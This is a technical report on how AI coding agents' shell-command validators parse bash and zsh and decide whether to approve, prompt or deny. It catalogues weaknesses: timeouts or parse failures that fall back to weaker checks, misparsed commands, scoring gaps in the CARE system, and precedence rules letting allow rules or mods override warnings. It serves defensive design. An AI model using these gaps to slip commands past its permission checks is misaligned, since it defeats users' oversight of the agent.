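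Variables cause more trouble, because the shell expands the target like other words. Given `npm test > "$LOG"`, safecmd substitutes the value from the environment and checks the result. That works if the shell starts with the same environment and nothing earlier on the line changes `LOG`. Claude Code asks for approval if an output target contains a filename pattern or starts with `~`. *bash_path_lint.rs*, a path check in the Rust package koda_core, deliberately ignores targets that contain variables or substitutions. According to its documentation, it guards against accidents, and a sandbox is meant to handle hostile input. That is reasonable for a warning tool, but a validator that approves commands should escalate any target it can't resolve.

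### Here-documents and what the shell expands in them

Quotation marks around a here-document's closing marker determine whether the shell changes the lines of input:

```
cat << 'END'
Today is $(date)
END
```

This prints the middle line exactly as written. Without the quotation marks around `END`, bash would run `date` and insert the output. Bash performs parameter expansion, command substitution and arithmetic expansion in a here-document unless any part of the marker is quoted.

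The validator needs to check whether the marker is quoted and, if it isn't, check command substitutions in the body as it would anywhere else. If it treated every body as plain data, it would miss the `date` command in the unquoted version. Treating every body as shell text could cause a needless prompt or a wrong denial, because the validator would find a command in the quoted version that never runs.

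Here-strings are a one-line form of here-document. `cat <<< "Today is $(date)"` passes the expanded text, followed by a newline, to `cat`. Bash performs substitutions in the text unless it is single-quoted, but doesn't split the result into words or match it against filenames.

Claude Code doesn't apply its file rules to the input of a here-document or here-string, because that input doesn't come from a file. The input's effect depends on the program that receives it. `cat` copies the text, while `python3` runs it as a program. If the receiving program is a shell, the input is another script, and the validator has to parse it as it would the argument of `bash -c`.

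safecmd's parsing module adds the here-document's body to the argv as an extra item, so `echo` followed by a two-line here-document becomes a list of two strings. In bash, `echo` receives only its own name in its argv and ignores the input. The difference is harmless for rules that match the first words of a command, but a rule that examines every argument would test text that isn't in the program's actual argv.

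### Codex's routine for a single command

Agents often use a here-document to run a short program without saving it to a file:

```
python3 << 'PY'
print("salt and pepper")
PY
```

Codex's word-only parser rejects this script, so Codex used to compare its rules with the outer `bash` call, and a rule for `python3` didn't match. In February 2026, viyatb-oai (2026), in *fix(core): canonicalize wrapper approvals and support heredoc prefix*, added a second routine for such scripts. It works in four steps:

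1. It parses the script and stops if the tree contains an error or has no `heredoc_redirect` node. Looking for the characters `<<` would be less accurate, because `echo $((1<<2))` contains them as an arithmetic operator.
2. It searches the whole tree for `command` nodes and stops unless there is exactly one. An `echo done` after the here-document is enough to end the attempt, and so is a substitution that runs another command.
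3. It requires the program's name and arguments to be plain words or numbers, without quotation marks or expansions.
4. It returns the argv, here `["python3"]`, for comparison with the rules.

The routine accepts both quoted and unquoted markers. If it can't extract a single command, Codex falls back on its earlier behaviour and doesn't widen any permission.

This saves prompts for users who already trust `python3`. But the rule matches only the program's name, and the here-document determines what Python does, so an allow rule for an interpreter approves any program the model writes for it. The extracted argv also leaves out other redirections and any assignments attached to the command, so a validator that uses this method has to check those separately.

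### Assignments before a command

An assignment in front of a program's name sets a variable for that program alone. In an example from Oregon State University's *Variable Assignment and Redirection*, the shell runs `x=12` and then `x=13 printenv x`. `printenv` gets the value 13, but the shell's own `x` remains 12. An assignment on its own changes the shell's variable, which affects later commands on the same line.

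The argv of `NODE_ENV=test npm test` is `["npm", "test"]`, but both parsers keep the assignment inside the `command` node. A validator that skips the assignment builds the correct argv but loses information about what the command will do.

Some variables determine what code runs. Changing `PATH` can change which file `npm` refers to. On Linux, `LD_PRELOAD` makes the system load an additional library into a program. `BASH_ENV` names a file that bash runs before a script. Many programs also define their own variables, for instance to choose the text editor or pager they launch.

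agent-code-lib reports assignments to nine variables, including these three. Such a list can cover the shell and the system's program loader fairly well, but it can't keep up with the variables that individual programs define. The safer method, which Claude Code uses for its allow rules, is a short list of permitted variables, with escalation for all others.

A checker can apply the list only if the parser passes on the variable's name. For `FOO=bar echo hello`, safecmd's parsing module returns the argv `["echo", "hello"]` and records that the text contains an assignment, but not which variable it sets. With that information, a checker can only accept all assignments or refuse them all. The parser in agent-code-lib keeps each variable's name and value.

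The validator also has to search the assigned value for nested commands, because `BUILD_DATE=$(date) npm test` runs `date` before the tests. Even a literal value can matter. `NODE_ENV=test` is a normal setting for a test run, but in some projects `NODE_ENV=production` would make the same tests use the live configuration. A careful policy can permit `NODE_ENV` only with the value `test`, and only before the programs that need it.

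## Does the validator stop when it meets syntax it does not recognise?

That depends on whether the developers listed what to accept or what to flag. Codex and Claude Code list the node types they accept and do not automatically approve a command that contains any other type. The Rust library agent-code-lib lists what its developers consider risky and ignores everything else, so unfamiliar syntax passes unless it contains something on the list.

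### Two walks over the same tree

A walk with a list of accepted types looks like this:

```
function walk_accepted(tree):
    commands = []
    for each node in tree:
        if node.type is not in ACCEPTED_TYPES:
            return ASK
        if node.type is "command":
            add node to commands
    return commands        # the rules now judge each one
```

A walk with a list of risky types is just as short:

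```
function walk_risky(tree):
    findings = []
    for each node in tree:
        if node.type is in RISKY_TYPES and its content looks dangerous:
            add node to findings
    return findings        # the caller treats an empty list as safe
```

Take a loop that counts the lines in each text file:

`for f in *.txt; do wc -l "$f"; done`

If `for_statement` isn't on the accepted list, the first walk stops there and the user gets a prompt. The second walk has no entry for loops, so it moves on to the nodes inside, finds `wc`, which isn't a risky program, and returns an empty list. The second result is better for this loop. The second walk also searches inside constructs that its developers never thought about, which the first does not do.

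The two behave very differently when the grammar changes. The names on the right of the arrows below are invented for illustration.

| Change in the grammar | Accepted list | Risky list |
|---|---|---|
| A new type for syntax that the grammar used to reject | Asks until the developers add the type | Searches inside the new node but ignores what the node itself does |
| `command` → `simple_command` | Asks about every command | Finds no programs, so never reports one |
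| `file_redirect` → `redirection` | Asks about every redirection | Finds no redirections, but still finds programs |

After the second change, a product with an accepted list would prompt for every `ls`, and users would complain the same day. With a risky list, nothing visible would happen, because the list of findings is empty both when the commands are harmless and when the search has stopped working.

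Codex's bash parser did not recognise `concatenation` nodes until December 2025. According to *Handle concatenation nodes in bash command parser for exec policy (#8395)*, a single such node, as in `rg -n "foo" -g"*.py"`, made the whole parse fail, so a rule for `rg` had no effect. The failure did not give any command extra permissions. Codex's developers fixed it by adding 86 lines to one file.

A list of accepted node types doesn't help when one of those types starts to cover more syntax. Brace lists such as `{salt,pepper}.txt` are already plain `word` nodes in tree-sitter-bash, and a later version could move other syntax into `word` without adding or renaming any node type. The validator would still accept those nodes and might misread their text. Developers can guard against this by pinning the grammar's version and, before upgrading, comparing the trees that the old and new versions produce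 for a set of sample commands.

### A risky-node extractor in practice

The source code of *agent-code-lib 0.8.6* on docs.rs follows the second pattern closely. Its `parse_bash` function parses the text and records the program names, assignments, substitutions and redirections it finds. Another function, `check_parsed_security`, compares that record with fixed lists, including one of twelve program names, and returns a list of violations. In the library's tests, `cargo test --release` counts as safe because the list of violations is empty.

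The walk uses a Rust `match` statement to choose which code to run for each node type. Types without their own branch, including `ERROR`, match the default branch `_ => {}`, which does nothing, and the function then visits the node's children. The code never calls `has_error`, and the record has no field for syntax errors, so the calling program can't detect them from the record.

For example, `ls &&` is invalid because nothing follows the operator. Tree-sitter still returns a tree, `parse_bash` returns a record, and the list of violations is empty. This is harmless because bash also rejects the text. But the function would treat valid bash that the grammar can't parse the same way, and the shell would run code that the record only partly describes.

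The record also contains four yes-or-no fields, for pipes, chains, subshells and process substitutions, but `check_parsed_security` reads none of them. So even some node types that the extractor recognises do not affect this check, though another part of a product could use the fields.

The tests would catch the crudest failures. One requires the extractor to find `ls` in `ls -la`, so it would fail if the grammar renamed `command`. No test covers process substitution, and none would fail if the grammar added a new node type. The extractor would be much safer if it tested `has_error` first, collected the names of any types that have no branch, and returned both results with the record, so that the calling program could escalate. The change would be small, and the existing `match` statement already marks where the code would go.

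Such a check can still be useful for warnings or deny rules. It isn't enough on its own to allow a command, because an empty list doesn't show that the extractor recognised all of the command's syntax.

### How Claude Code decides that a command is too complex

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code shows a prompt when it can't fully parse a command, but the documentation explains little of the mechanism. The same prompt appears for any command longer than 10,000 characters, because the analysis doesn't handle commands that long. The release notes confirm that the parser is tree-sitter. In March 2026, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.72* reported fewer needless prompts because "tree-sitter parsing" now handled variable assignments and some other constructs.

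The fuller account comes from finisky, who described the design as it stood in April 2026. A command passes through four stages, and each can end the analysis with the result `too-complex`, which leads to a prompt:

1. Claude Code searches the raw text for characters and combinations that tree-sitter and the shell are known to interpret differently.
2. Tree-sitter parses the text, with limits of 50 milliseconds and 50,000 nodes.
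3. The validator walks the tree with a list of accepted node types.
4. It checks each argv for programs that run their arguments as shell code.

In the third stage, every accepted node type has a role. The validator goes into structural nodes such as `program`, skips separators such as `&&`, builds an argv from each `command`, and works out the text of each `word`. If it meets a type with no role, it treats the whole command as too complex, even if the rest of the tree is simple.

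The first stage exists because a tree can contain only accepted types and still be wrong. It looks for control characters, unusual Unicode spaces, a backslash followed by whitespace, two kinds of expansion that only zsh has, and certain mixtures of braces and quotation marks. Some harmless commands fail this check. For example, `wc -l salt\ list.txt` counts the lines in a file named `salt list.txt`, and the backslash is a normal way to escape the space. Bash removes the backslash, but tree-sitter keeps it in the node's text, so an argv built from the tree would be wrong. Claude Code could decode the backslash, but it prompts the user instead. The agent can avoid the prompt by writing `wc -l "salt list.txt"`.

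Claude Code's developers add an early check when they learn of a new disagreement between the parsers, so these checks can't cover disagreements that nobody has reported. The accepted list protects against unfamiliar node types, but the early checks protect against familiar types with the wrong contents only in known cases.

The fourth stage covers about 20 shell builtins, commands that the shell runs itself. `eval "ls recipes"` has a simple tree and a correct argv, but `eval` runs its argument as a new command. Claude Code classes such commands as `too-complex`, with a few exceptions such as `command -v npm`, which only looks up where `npm` is. It does the same with a wrapper such as `timeout` or `nice` if the validator doesn't recognise one of its options, because the validator then can't determine where the inner command begins.

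Anthropic's documentation gives `npm test &&` as an example of an incomplete command. Claude Code treats it as unparseable and doesn't split it to match it against allow rules, so a rule that covers every `npm` command doesn't approve it. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) lists a fix that makes malformed commands ending in `&&` or `||` always require approval, which suggests that some previously ran without it.

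The prompt doesn't always go to a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, while `bypassPermissions` mode skips permission prompts. According to Anthropic, users have also been able to turn on `denyInsteadOfPrompting` since 6 November 2026, which denies any call that would have waited for an answer and lets the agent continue. This setting suits unattended work, where a prompt would hold up the agent until someone noticed it.

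### Timeouts, missing parsers and other failures

The table lists the other places, besides the tree walk, where a validator can approve a command it hasn't fully analysed, and gives the safe behaviour for each.

| What happens | How it can lead to approval | Safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The tree contains an error or missing node | The validator checks tree-sitter's repaired version | Escalate before using anything else in the tree |
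| Parsing exceeds a limit | The validator uses a partial tree or a weaker check | Escalate |
| The parser doesn't load | The product skips the check or replaces it | Escalate every command until the parser loads |
| The tree yields no commands | "Every command is allowed" is true of an empty list | Escalate |
| The validator crashes or its answer is unreadable | The product takes the lack of a refusal as approval | Escalate |
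| A later rule says allow | The rule replaces an ask from the parser | Keep the stricter verdict |

A validator needs a time limit on parsing, or one very long command could hold up the agent. But an attacker who can influence the command can make it slow to parse and trigger the limit on purpose, so the code that handles a timeout needs to be as strict as the rest. In Claude Code, finisky found that a missing parser and a timeout return different results. A missing parser returns `parse-unavailable`, which sends the command to the older checks based on regular expressions. A timeout returns `too-complex`, which leads straight to a prompt. If a timeout also returned `parse-unavailable`, an attacker could use a slow command to reach the older checks and avoid some of the newer ones.

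Because of the 50-millisecond limit, the same command may parse in time on an idle computer and time out on a busy one, so a user can get a prompt for a command that ran without one an hour earlier. Limits on length or on the number of nodes don't depend on the computer's speed. A timeout can only add a prompt, so the inconsistency is annoying but doesn't weaken the validator.

LLxprt Code's parsing module, from Vybestack, has a function that returns `null` both when parsing fails and when tree-sitter isn't available. The calling code can't distinguish these cases from that value alone, although a separate function reports whether a parser exists. If the caller switches to regular expressions on every `null`, a command that tree-sitter couldn't parse gets the weaker check. When parsing succeeds, the module reports syntax errors separately from the list of commands, so a caller that reads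 only the list would miss them.

Vybestack's module caches the result of loading the parser, so a single failure at startup may last for the rest of the session. A product in this state should tell the user why every command now needs approval, or the prompts will look like a fault in the rules.

When a validator can't parse a command, falling back to string matching is wrong for an allow verdict, because the validator can ask the user instead. The argument for a fallback is that a product should keep working when one component fails, and some check seems better than none. But for every command that reaches the fallback, the product is only as strict as its weaker checker. String matching is acceptable as a fallback for deny rules, where a match can only block a command or cause a prompt. Codex also falls back when it can't split a script, but it then compares the whole `bash -lc` call as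 one command, which makes a match harder to get.

Codex's older TypeScript version handled unrecognised syntax well, even though it used shell-quote and built no syntax tree. Its developers had noticed that shell-quote couldn't parse some valid commands, so when the library raised an exception, the code prompted the user instead of approving a command it couldn't parse or blocking valid work.

Anthropic recently removed a fallback in a related part of Claude Code. In auto mode, a check on Anthropic's servers can judge a call. When the server couldn't, a classifier built into Claude Code used to take over in some configurations. Since 6 November 2026, if telemetry or feature flags are off, Claude Code has instead asked the user about such calls or denied them, unless the user turns off the server-side check. Users of some cloud providers kept the earlier behaviour. The classifier uses a language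 model rather than a syntax check, but the reason to avoid silently switching checkers is the same.

Many people add a validator to an agent as a hook, a piece of their own code that the product calls before each action. If the hook fails, the product must either run the action or block it. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic added an option for hook callbacks in its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The option, `onFailure: "block"`, makes a failed callback block the action "instead of letting it run". Developers whose validators run as such callbacks should set it, because otherwise an unhandled exception from the parser could result in the command being approved.

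Developers who use a language model as a judge must also decide what happens when its reply isn't recognised. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, CARE's judge denies a command if its reply isn't one of the two expected words. The researchers set up two of the comparison systems to allow the command instead.

### CARE's rule for failed parses

If bashlex can't parse a command, CARE, the research system that scores commands for risk, checks the original and rewritten text for high-risk tokens. If either contains one, CARE denies the command immediately. Otherwise, it goes on to score the command. Liu and colleagues describe this rule as failing closed, so that a syntax failure can't become an easy way around the check.

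Denying every command that bashlex can't parse would block harmless ones such as `echo $((2 + 3))`, which raises an exception because bashlex has no code for arithmetic expansion. CARE can also do much of its work without a tree, because most of its evidence comes from program names, paths and known patterns. When the researchers removed the layer that analyses structure, the share of dangerous commands that CARE detected without its judge fell only from 75.9% to 73.2%.

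The rule leaves a gap, however, for commands with no high-risk token. Suppose a project has its own harmless program, `recipe-tool`, which isn't in CARE's list of about 250 programs, and the agent proposes `recipe-tool $((2 + 3))`. If bashlex fails and nothing else raises the risk, the calculation is:

score = 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.105

This is below the default limit of 0.15, so CARE allows the command without having parsed its structure or identified what the program does. The failed parse adds nothing to the score. If the argument were `$(date)`, which bashlex can parse, the total would be 0.135. So a command can score lower when the parser fails than when it finds a substitution. The path check may also have fewer paths to examine, since it takes them from the tree.

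The evidence for the rule comes from 65 dangerous commands that the researchers tested in several shells. Bashlex couldn't parse 11% of the bash versions, about seven commands. The researchers call this group a "strict DENY bucket rather than an evasion surface", but under their own rule that is true only if every command in it contains a high-risk token. CARE also failed to detect 11% of the bash versions, and the published rates don't show whether these were the same commands. Because all 65 commands were dangerous, they were more likely than ordinary commands to contain a high-risk token. The test therefore provides little evidence about parse failures in commands whose words look harmless.

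CARE could use its existing warning verdict as the minimum for any command that fails to parse, whatever the score, and pass the command to its judge. This would probably add little overhead. In its main test, CARE consulted the judge on 23 of 549 commands, and 99% of its decisions took less than about 50 milliseconds. In the version without a judge, which blocks every command that gets a warning, the change would block more harmless commands, including the arithmetic example.

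CARE's rule is looser than Claude Code's because CARE looks for signs of danger, so a lack of evidence lowers the score. A validator that enforces a user's allow rules needs evidence that the rules cover the command, and a failed parse provides none.

### Which decision may override which

The validator may return an ask verdict because a user wrote a rule that requires a prompt for `git commit`, or because it failed to interpret the command. The user's rule is a preference, which the user can reasonably replace with a more specific rule. An allow rule can't resolve a failure to interpret, because the validator still can't determine what it would be approving.

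Qwen Code mixed the two when it let a user's allow rule cancel the parser's warning. To prevent this, a validator can keep the sources apart. Let *S* be ask if the validator can't interpret the command, and allow if it can. Let *R* be the verdict from the rules. With allow < ask < deny, the final verdict is:

*V* = max(*S*, *R*)

When *S* is ask, a rule can then change the result to deny but never to allow. The formula works with any method of choosing *R*, including the priority numbers in Google's Gemini CLI, as long as *S* is not ranked with the rules. If the parser's warning were another rule with a priority number, a user could accidentally write a rule that outranks it.

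One defensible exception is a command whose full text the user has already approved. The validator can compare the command with the approved text without parsing either, and the shell will receive exactly what the user approved. GitHub's specification permits this when the parser finds no command names. The approval has to be for the literal text, though. Claude Code treats a `*` in a rule as a wildcard, so a user can't write an exact rule for a command that contains a `*`. Even an exact match doesn't guarantee the same effect, because variables and files may have changed since the approval.

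Claude Code always checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and this order also limits what hooks can do. A hook can return "allow" to skip a prompt, but a matching deny rule still blocks the call, and a matching ask rule still prompts. Since 6 November 2026, Claude Code has refused a command instead of asking when a session has an ask rule for that exact command and a broader deny rule also covers it.

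Mods, another kind of add-on for Claude Code, have more power and can return a decision after the hooks have run. On a computer with settings managed by an organisation, or with a Team or Enterprise login, a mod's approval doesn't override a deny rule, an ask rule or a hook's refusal by default. Without either, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks. Since 9 November 2026, calls made by a mod itself have also run without prompts, even under the user's own ask rules, although deny rules still apply to them. The order of the rules therefore protects individual users only if they trust the mods they install.

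In OpenAI's Codex, administrators can add restrictive rules. A project's rules load only after the user has trusted the project's configuration, so a stranger's repository cannot supply allow rules before then.

A validator can also fail to interpret a rule. Anthropic's treatment of file rules is a good model. An allow rule whose path isn't a usable pattern approves nothing, while a deny or ask rule with such a path still protects the file with exactly that path.

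The user makes the final decision, so they need to see what they are approving. Claude Code offers to save an approval only if the prompt can show everything the saved rule would allow. Since 30 October 2026, users also can't approve a call from its list of recently blocked calls if they can't read the call in full, for example because it doesn't fit in the terminal window. For a command that the validator couldn't parse, approving the complete text once is safer than saving a prefix, because the validator can't reliably tell which later commands would be similar.

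## How much of bash and zsh do the grammars cover?

Tree-sitter-bash and bashlex both handle everyday bash, such as pipelines, quoted text and simple loops, but neither covers all of bash or supports zsh-only syntax. The evidence is mostly bug reports, other developers' test suites and one small experiment, so it is better for identifying gaps than for estimating how often an agent will run into them.

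### Rejected commands and misread commands

A parser can fail on a valid command in two ways. It can reject the command, as bashlex does with `echo $((2 + 3))`, and a strict validator then prompts the user needlessly. It can also return a well-formed tree that doesn't match how the shell parses the command. The validator then applies its rules to the wrong list of commands and can't detect the error from the tree.

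The soundness condition, *G*(*s*) = *B*(*s*), therefore doesn't have to hold for every text. It has to hold for every text that the parser accepts:

for every *s*, either the parser reports an error or *G*(*s*) = *B*(*s*)

Suppose one parser rejects 50 of 1,000 ordinary commands and parses the other 950 correctly, while another accepts all 1,000 but misparses one. The first is safer despite its lower coverage, because it causes at most 50 extra prompts, while the second may lead a validator to approve a command that is missing from the syntax tree. Anyone who can steer the agent can also choose the command text, and would use the misparsed form every time.

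In *Parable*, the documentation for a parser built to match bash, ldayton writes that "95% coverage is 100% inadequate" for security. This is right for a validator that assumes every tree it receives is correct, but one that fails closed can work with 95% coverage or much less.

### Why bash is hard to parse from outside

The meaning of a character in bash depends heavily on where it appears. In `[[ salt < pepper ]]`, the `<` compares two words alphabetically. In `[ salt < pepper ]`, it redirects input from a file called `pepper`, because `[[` is part of bash's grammar, while `[` is an ordinary command that takes `]` as its last argument. Bash's parser handles many such cases in hand-written C code, and anyone who writes a separate grammar has to find and reproduce them.

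Some commands also change how bash parses the text after them. Sabar (2024), in *Bash-Compliant PaSh*, an undergraduate thesis at Brown University, gives this example:

```
shopt -s extglob
ls !(*.txt)
```

The first line turns on extended patterns, and the second lists every file whose name doesn't end in `.txt`. With extended patterns off, the second line is a syntax error. The script works because bash runs the first line before it parses the second. If a semicolon replaces the line break, bash parses both commands while the option is still off, and rejects them.

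A validator parses the whole text before any of it runs, so it has to assume whether extended patterns are on. The bash parser *Rable* requires the calling program to pass `true` or `false` for this setting each time it parses a command. A wrong setting often produces an error, which is safe. But some text is valid under both settings and parses differently under each, so the validator needs to know how the product starts its shell.

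Aliases cause a similar problem. An alias is a word that bash replaces with other text before it parses the command. If a user has defined `count` as an alias for `wc -l`, a parser finds a program called `count` in `count notes.txt`, but bash runs `wc`. The replacement can contain an opening quotation mark, which changes where the next string ends. In another of Sabar's examples, a script defines an alias only if some other program succeeds, so no parser can determine whether the alias exists without running that program. Sabar concludes that a completely correct bash parser would also have to execute the script.

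This problem is smaller for coding agents, because bash ignores aliases in non-interactive shells unless someone turns them on, and agents usually run commands non-interactively. A product can also start bash with fixed options, and its validator can escalate any text that uses `alias`, `shopt` or another builtin that affects parsing.

The bash version also matters, because a parser that matches one version perfectly may parse a command differently from the version on the user's computer. Apple ships version 3.2 with macOS, while many Linux systems have a 5.x release. Version 5.3, from July 2025, added a form of command substitution that runs the nested command in the current shell. Bashlex's latest release is from January 2023, so it has no rule for this form.

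### What bashlex lacks

ldayton describes bashlex as incomplete and lists here-documents, arrays and arithmetic among the things it can't parse. The list is short, comes from the developer of a competing parser and includes no failing examples. It does apply to the current release, though. ldayton tests Parable against bash 5.3, so the comparison dates from 2025 or later, after bashlex's latest release.

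| Construct | Example | Bashlex 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expansion | `echo $((2 + 3))` | Raises `NotImplementedError` |
| Arrays | `ITEMS=(salt pepper)` | Fails, by ldayton's account |
| Here-documents | `cat << END` | Has a node type for them, so the failures probably concern particular forms |
| Deeply nested process substitution | – | Fails in tests by Liu and colleagues |
| More complicated parameter expansions | `${ITEM#sa}` | Accepts the text but creates no child nodes for it |

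ldayton's claim about here-documents is too broad, since bashlex's tree format has a place for them. The claim about arithmetic is correct and matters in practice, because scripts often count things.

A caller can escalate when bashlex raises an exception. For the last row, however, bashlex raises no exception and returns a tree that has no structure for part of the text, a limitation its documentation lists. A validator that uses bashlex should therefore escalate every `${...}` that isn't on a short list of plain forms.

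### What tree-sitter-bash gets wrong

Tree-sitter's bash grammar lists three references: the bash manual page, the POSIX standard and mvdan/sh, a shell parser written in Go. Its developers thus worked from descriptions of the language and from another parser, and any misunderstanding stays in the grammar until someone reports it.

Ecosyste.ms' *Bash grammar for tree-sitter* counted 35 open issues in February 2025, and Snyk's *tree-sitter-bash vulnerabilities* lists 48 in an undated snapshot. ldayton mentions "many open parsing bugs". These counts are a poor measure of coverage, since an issue may concern a build problem or a missing feature, and a single fault can affect many commands. The faults' effects on the tree are more informative.

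Several faults concern here-documents. *bug#59633* (miha, 2022), sent to the Emacs developers in November 2022, describes a syntax tree that lacked an expansion at the end of a here-document. Fu (2022) attributed the fault to tree-sitter-bash and reported it to that project as issue 139. Another fault from the same period made the parser treat the commands after certain here-documents as part of the body. openSUSE's *tree-sitter-bash.changes* lists two fixes to the handling of closing markers in version 0.23.0; the other changes through 0.23.3 mostly concern bindings and publishing. Here-documents depend on the grammar's hand-written external scanner, so it isn't surprising that faults are concentrated there.

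When a grammar doesn't cover an expansion, a validator may fail to check a command nested inside it, while an editor only colours a few characters wrongly. The reports date from 2022, so developers should test the version they use to see whether the same faults remain.

Version 0.25.1 also has known faults. These include the merged lines that wrefactor reported and the defect Li found in November 2026, which can leave a command out of the tree.

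Products are slow to change grammar versions, so any fault affects them for longer. Debian's maintainers packaged version 0.25.1 of Tree-sitter's bash grammar in December 2025 and were still on it in June 2026, and Mistral Vibe used the same version in November. Dino moved the code editor Zed from 0.25.0 to 0.25.1 to get an improved grammar (*Update tree-sitter-bash to 0.25.1 (#44009)*). The change took only a few lines, but each product's developers have to make it separately. Developers should treat a fix that affects approvals as a security update.

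### Parsers that aim to match bash

Parable's developer began with the problem of agreement. ldayton modified bash 5.3 so that it reveals its internal syntax tree, and compares Parable's output with that tree. Where the two differ, bash is right by definition. The test collection is large:

| Source of the tests | Size |
|---|---|
| Bash's own test suite | 19,370 lines |
| Oils, another shell project | 2,495 tests |
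| Tree-sitter-bash | 125 tests |
| Written for Parable | More than 1,900 tests |

Parable is about 11,000 lines of Python, written almost entirely by AI models. That would be a reason for caution if a person had to judge the code by reading it, but each tree can be checked against an independent answer. ldayton claims that Parable matches bash on essentially all real-world examples. The project's fuzzer, a program that automatically generates unusual inputs, still finds obscure differences. These differences matter more in a validator than in most other uses, because an attacker would look for such inputs.

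Rable, the Rust version of Parable, passes all 1,604 of the Parable tests that its developers ran, and they report that its output is identical to Parable's. This is strong evidence that Rable agrees with Parable but weaker evidence that it agrees with bash, because Rable would still pass if it reproduced a mistake in Parable's expected results. The developers also have a smaller set of tests that compare Rable with bash directly. Parable now has more than 1,900 tests, so the 1,604 probably come from an earlier set.

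Both parsers are fast enough. *Rable* reports that a simple command takes 41 microseconds in Parable and 5 in Rable, while a complex script takes 640 microseconds in Parable and 67 in Rable. Claude Code's limit for parsing was 50 milliseconds, or 50,000 microseconds.

Sabar's libbash uses bash's own parser. Sabar changed bash's build settings to compile it into a library instead of a program, and wrote a start-up function that prepares the parser without running any commands. A Python function then calls bash's `read_command` repeatedly and copies each resulting tree into Python objects.

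Sabar tested libbash on the 473 scripts in bash's test suite, and 433 passed. The test parsed each script into a tree, printed the tree as a new script, and parsed that script into a second tree. To pass, the two trees had to match, and printing the second tree had to give the new script again. Sabar traced 39 of the 40 failures to bash's function for printing a tree as text, which a validator doesn't need, and one to the parser.

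The remaining failure involved a `case` statement inside a command substitution, with the keyword `esac` as one of its patterns. Because `esac` normally ends a `case` statement, bash needs an opening bracket before the pattern to distinguish the two, and that bracket was lost. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / mvdan/sh issues and pull requests* shows that the keyword has also caused trouble in mvdan/sh, which had an open fix for `esac` as the first pattern in September 2025.

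Sabar's speed tests measured PaSh, a tool that makes scripts faster by running parts of them in parallel. On ten short data-processing scripts, PaSh with libbash made them 1.58 times as fast on average at the lower of two levels of parallelism and 3.29 times as fast at the higher one. With the older parser, the figures were 1.56 and 3.30. So libbash didn't noticeably slow PaSh down on scripts that run for minutes, but a validator needs an answer in milliseconds, and Sabar didn't measure how long libbash takes to parse a command.

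Libbash also leaves substitutions for the validator to parse, because bash keeps them as text until it expands them. Libbash's tree for `"Today is $(date)"` has no separate node for `date`, only a flag that indicates a dollar sign. Sabar considered writing the missing analysis in Python but decided it was too much work for the project, because the corresponding function in bash is several thousand lines long. PaSh instead passes each word to `echo` in a separate shell and reads the result. That is fine for a script the user has already chosen to run, but not for a command still awaiting approval.

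Safecmd uses shfmt, a shell script formatter that builds on mvdan/sh and can output a syntax tree as JSON. *safecmd* presents shfmt as a robust parser that handles nested substitutions and here-documents. Many developers use shfmt on real scripts, which tends to expose faults in how it parses ordinary syntax. But ldayton reports that mvdan/sh targets POSIX with bash extensions and doesn't fully match bash.

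| Parser | Relation to bash | Evidence of agreement | Left for the validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parable | Separate parser, tested against trees from bash 5.3 | Thousands of tests, with rare differences remaining | Other bash versions, options and aliases |
| Rable | Reimplementation of Parable | 1,604 of 1,604 Parable tests | The same, plus any mistakes in Parable's tests |
| libbash | Bash's own parser | All but one of 473 scripts, by Sabar's count | Commands inside words, options and aliases |
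| shfmt | Separate parser, also a reference for tree-sitter-bash | Wide use, but not a full match according to ldayton | The differences from bash, options and aliases |

For a new validator that runs its commands in bash, Parable or Rable looks like the best starting point, because their developers measure the property that approvals depend on. A product that already uses tree-sitter-bash could keep it and run Rable as a second parser, escalating whenever the two produce different lists of commands. This would catch a fault in one parser unless the other had the same fault, and would add well under a millisecond for most commands. The comparison should use the extracted argvs, because comparing the trees would cause some extra prompts where they differ only in style.

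### Where zsh differs from bash

Zsh is the default shell on macOS, so many developers' agents use it. Most simple commands mean the same in both shells. The table shows harmless cases where the same text has different results under the default settings:

| Feature | Command | Bash | Zsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word splitting | `mkdir $ITEMS`, where `ITEMS` is `salt pepper` | Makes two directories | Makes one directory, named `salt pepper` |
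| Arrays | `wc -l $FILES`, where `FILES` is an array of three names | Passes the first name | Passes all three names |
| Patterns that match nothing | `ls *.txt` in an empty folder | Passes `*.txt` to `ls` | Reports an error and doesn't start `ls` |
| Glob qualifiers | `wc -l *(.)` | Reports a syntax error | Counts lines in regular files and skips directories |
| Expansion flags | `echo ${(U)ITEM}`, where `ITEM` is `salt` | Reports an error | Prints `SALT` |
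| Path expansion | `echo =npm` | Prints `=npm` | Prints the full path of the `npm` program |
| Short loops | `repeat 3 echo salt` | Looks for a program called `repeat` | Runs `echo salt` three times |

A glob qualifier is a condition in brackets after a filename pattern. In `*(.)`, the dot restricts the pattern to regular files, and other qualifiers select by size, age or owner. If bash's extended patterns are on, bash also accepts `*(.)`, but treats it as a pattern for names that consist only of dots. A parser can therefore read the same four characters in three ways, depending on which shell and which bash options it assumes.

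Expansion flags go in parentheses at the start of a `${...}` expansion and change how zsh processes the value. `U` converts it to capitals, and others split, join or sort it.

Most qualifiers and flags are harmless, but a few can run code. One qualifier runs shell code to test each filename, and one flag makes zsh expand a variable's value a second time, including any command substitutions it contains. Zsh also has an extra form of process substitution that saves the nested command's output in a temporary file. A zsh validator has to treat all of these like command substitution in bash. If it can't recognise them, it has to escalate any text that might contain them.

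Zsh also expands aliases in non-interactive shells, which bash doesn't do by default. Some zsh aliases apply anywhere on a line, not just to the program's name. If a user's startup files define one, zsh can replace even a plain argument before parsing the command.

### Checking zsh commands with a bash grammar

OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)* (2025) states that Codex parses both bash and zsh with tree-sitter-bash. In OpenAI's published code, the function that parses both has had the neutral name `try_parse_shell` since October 2025, but its comment still describes the input as bash source. The test added with zsh support contains only `ls`, which means the same in both shells.

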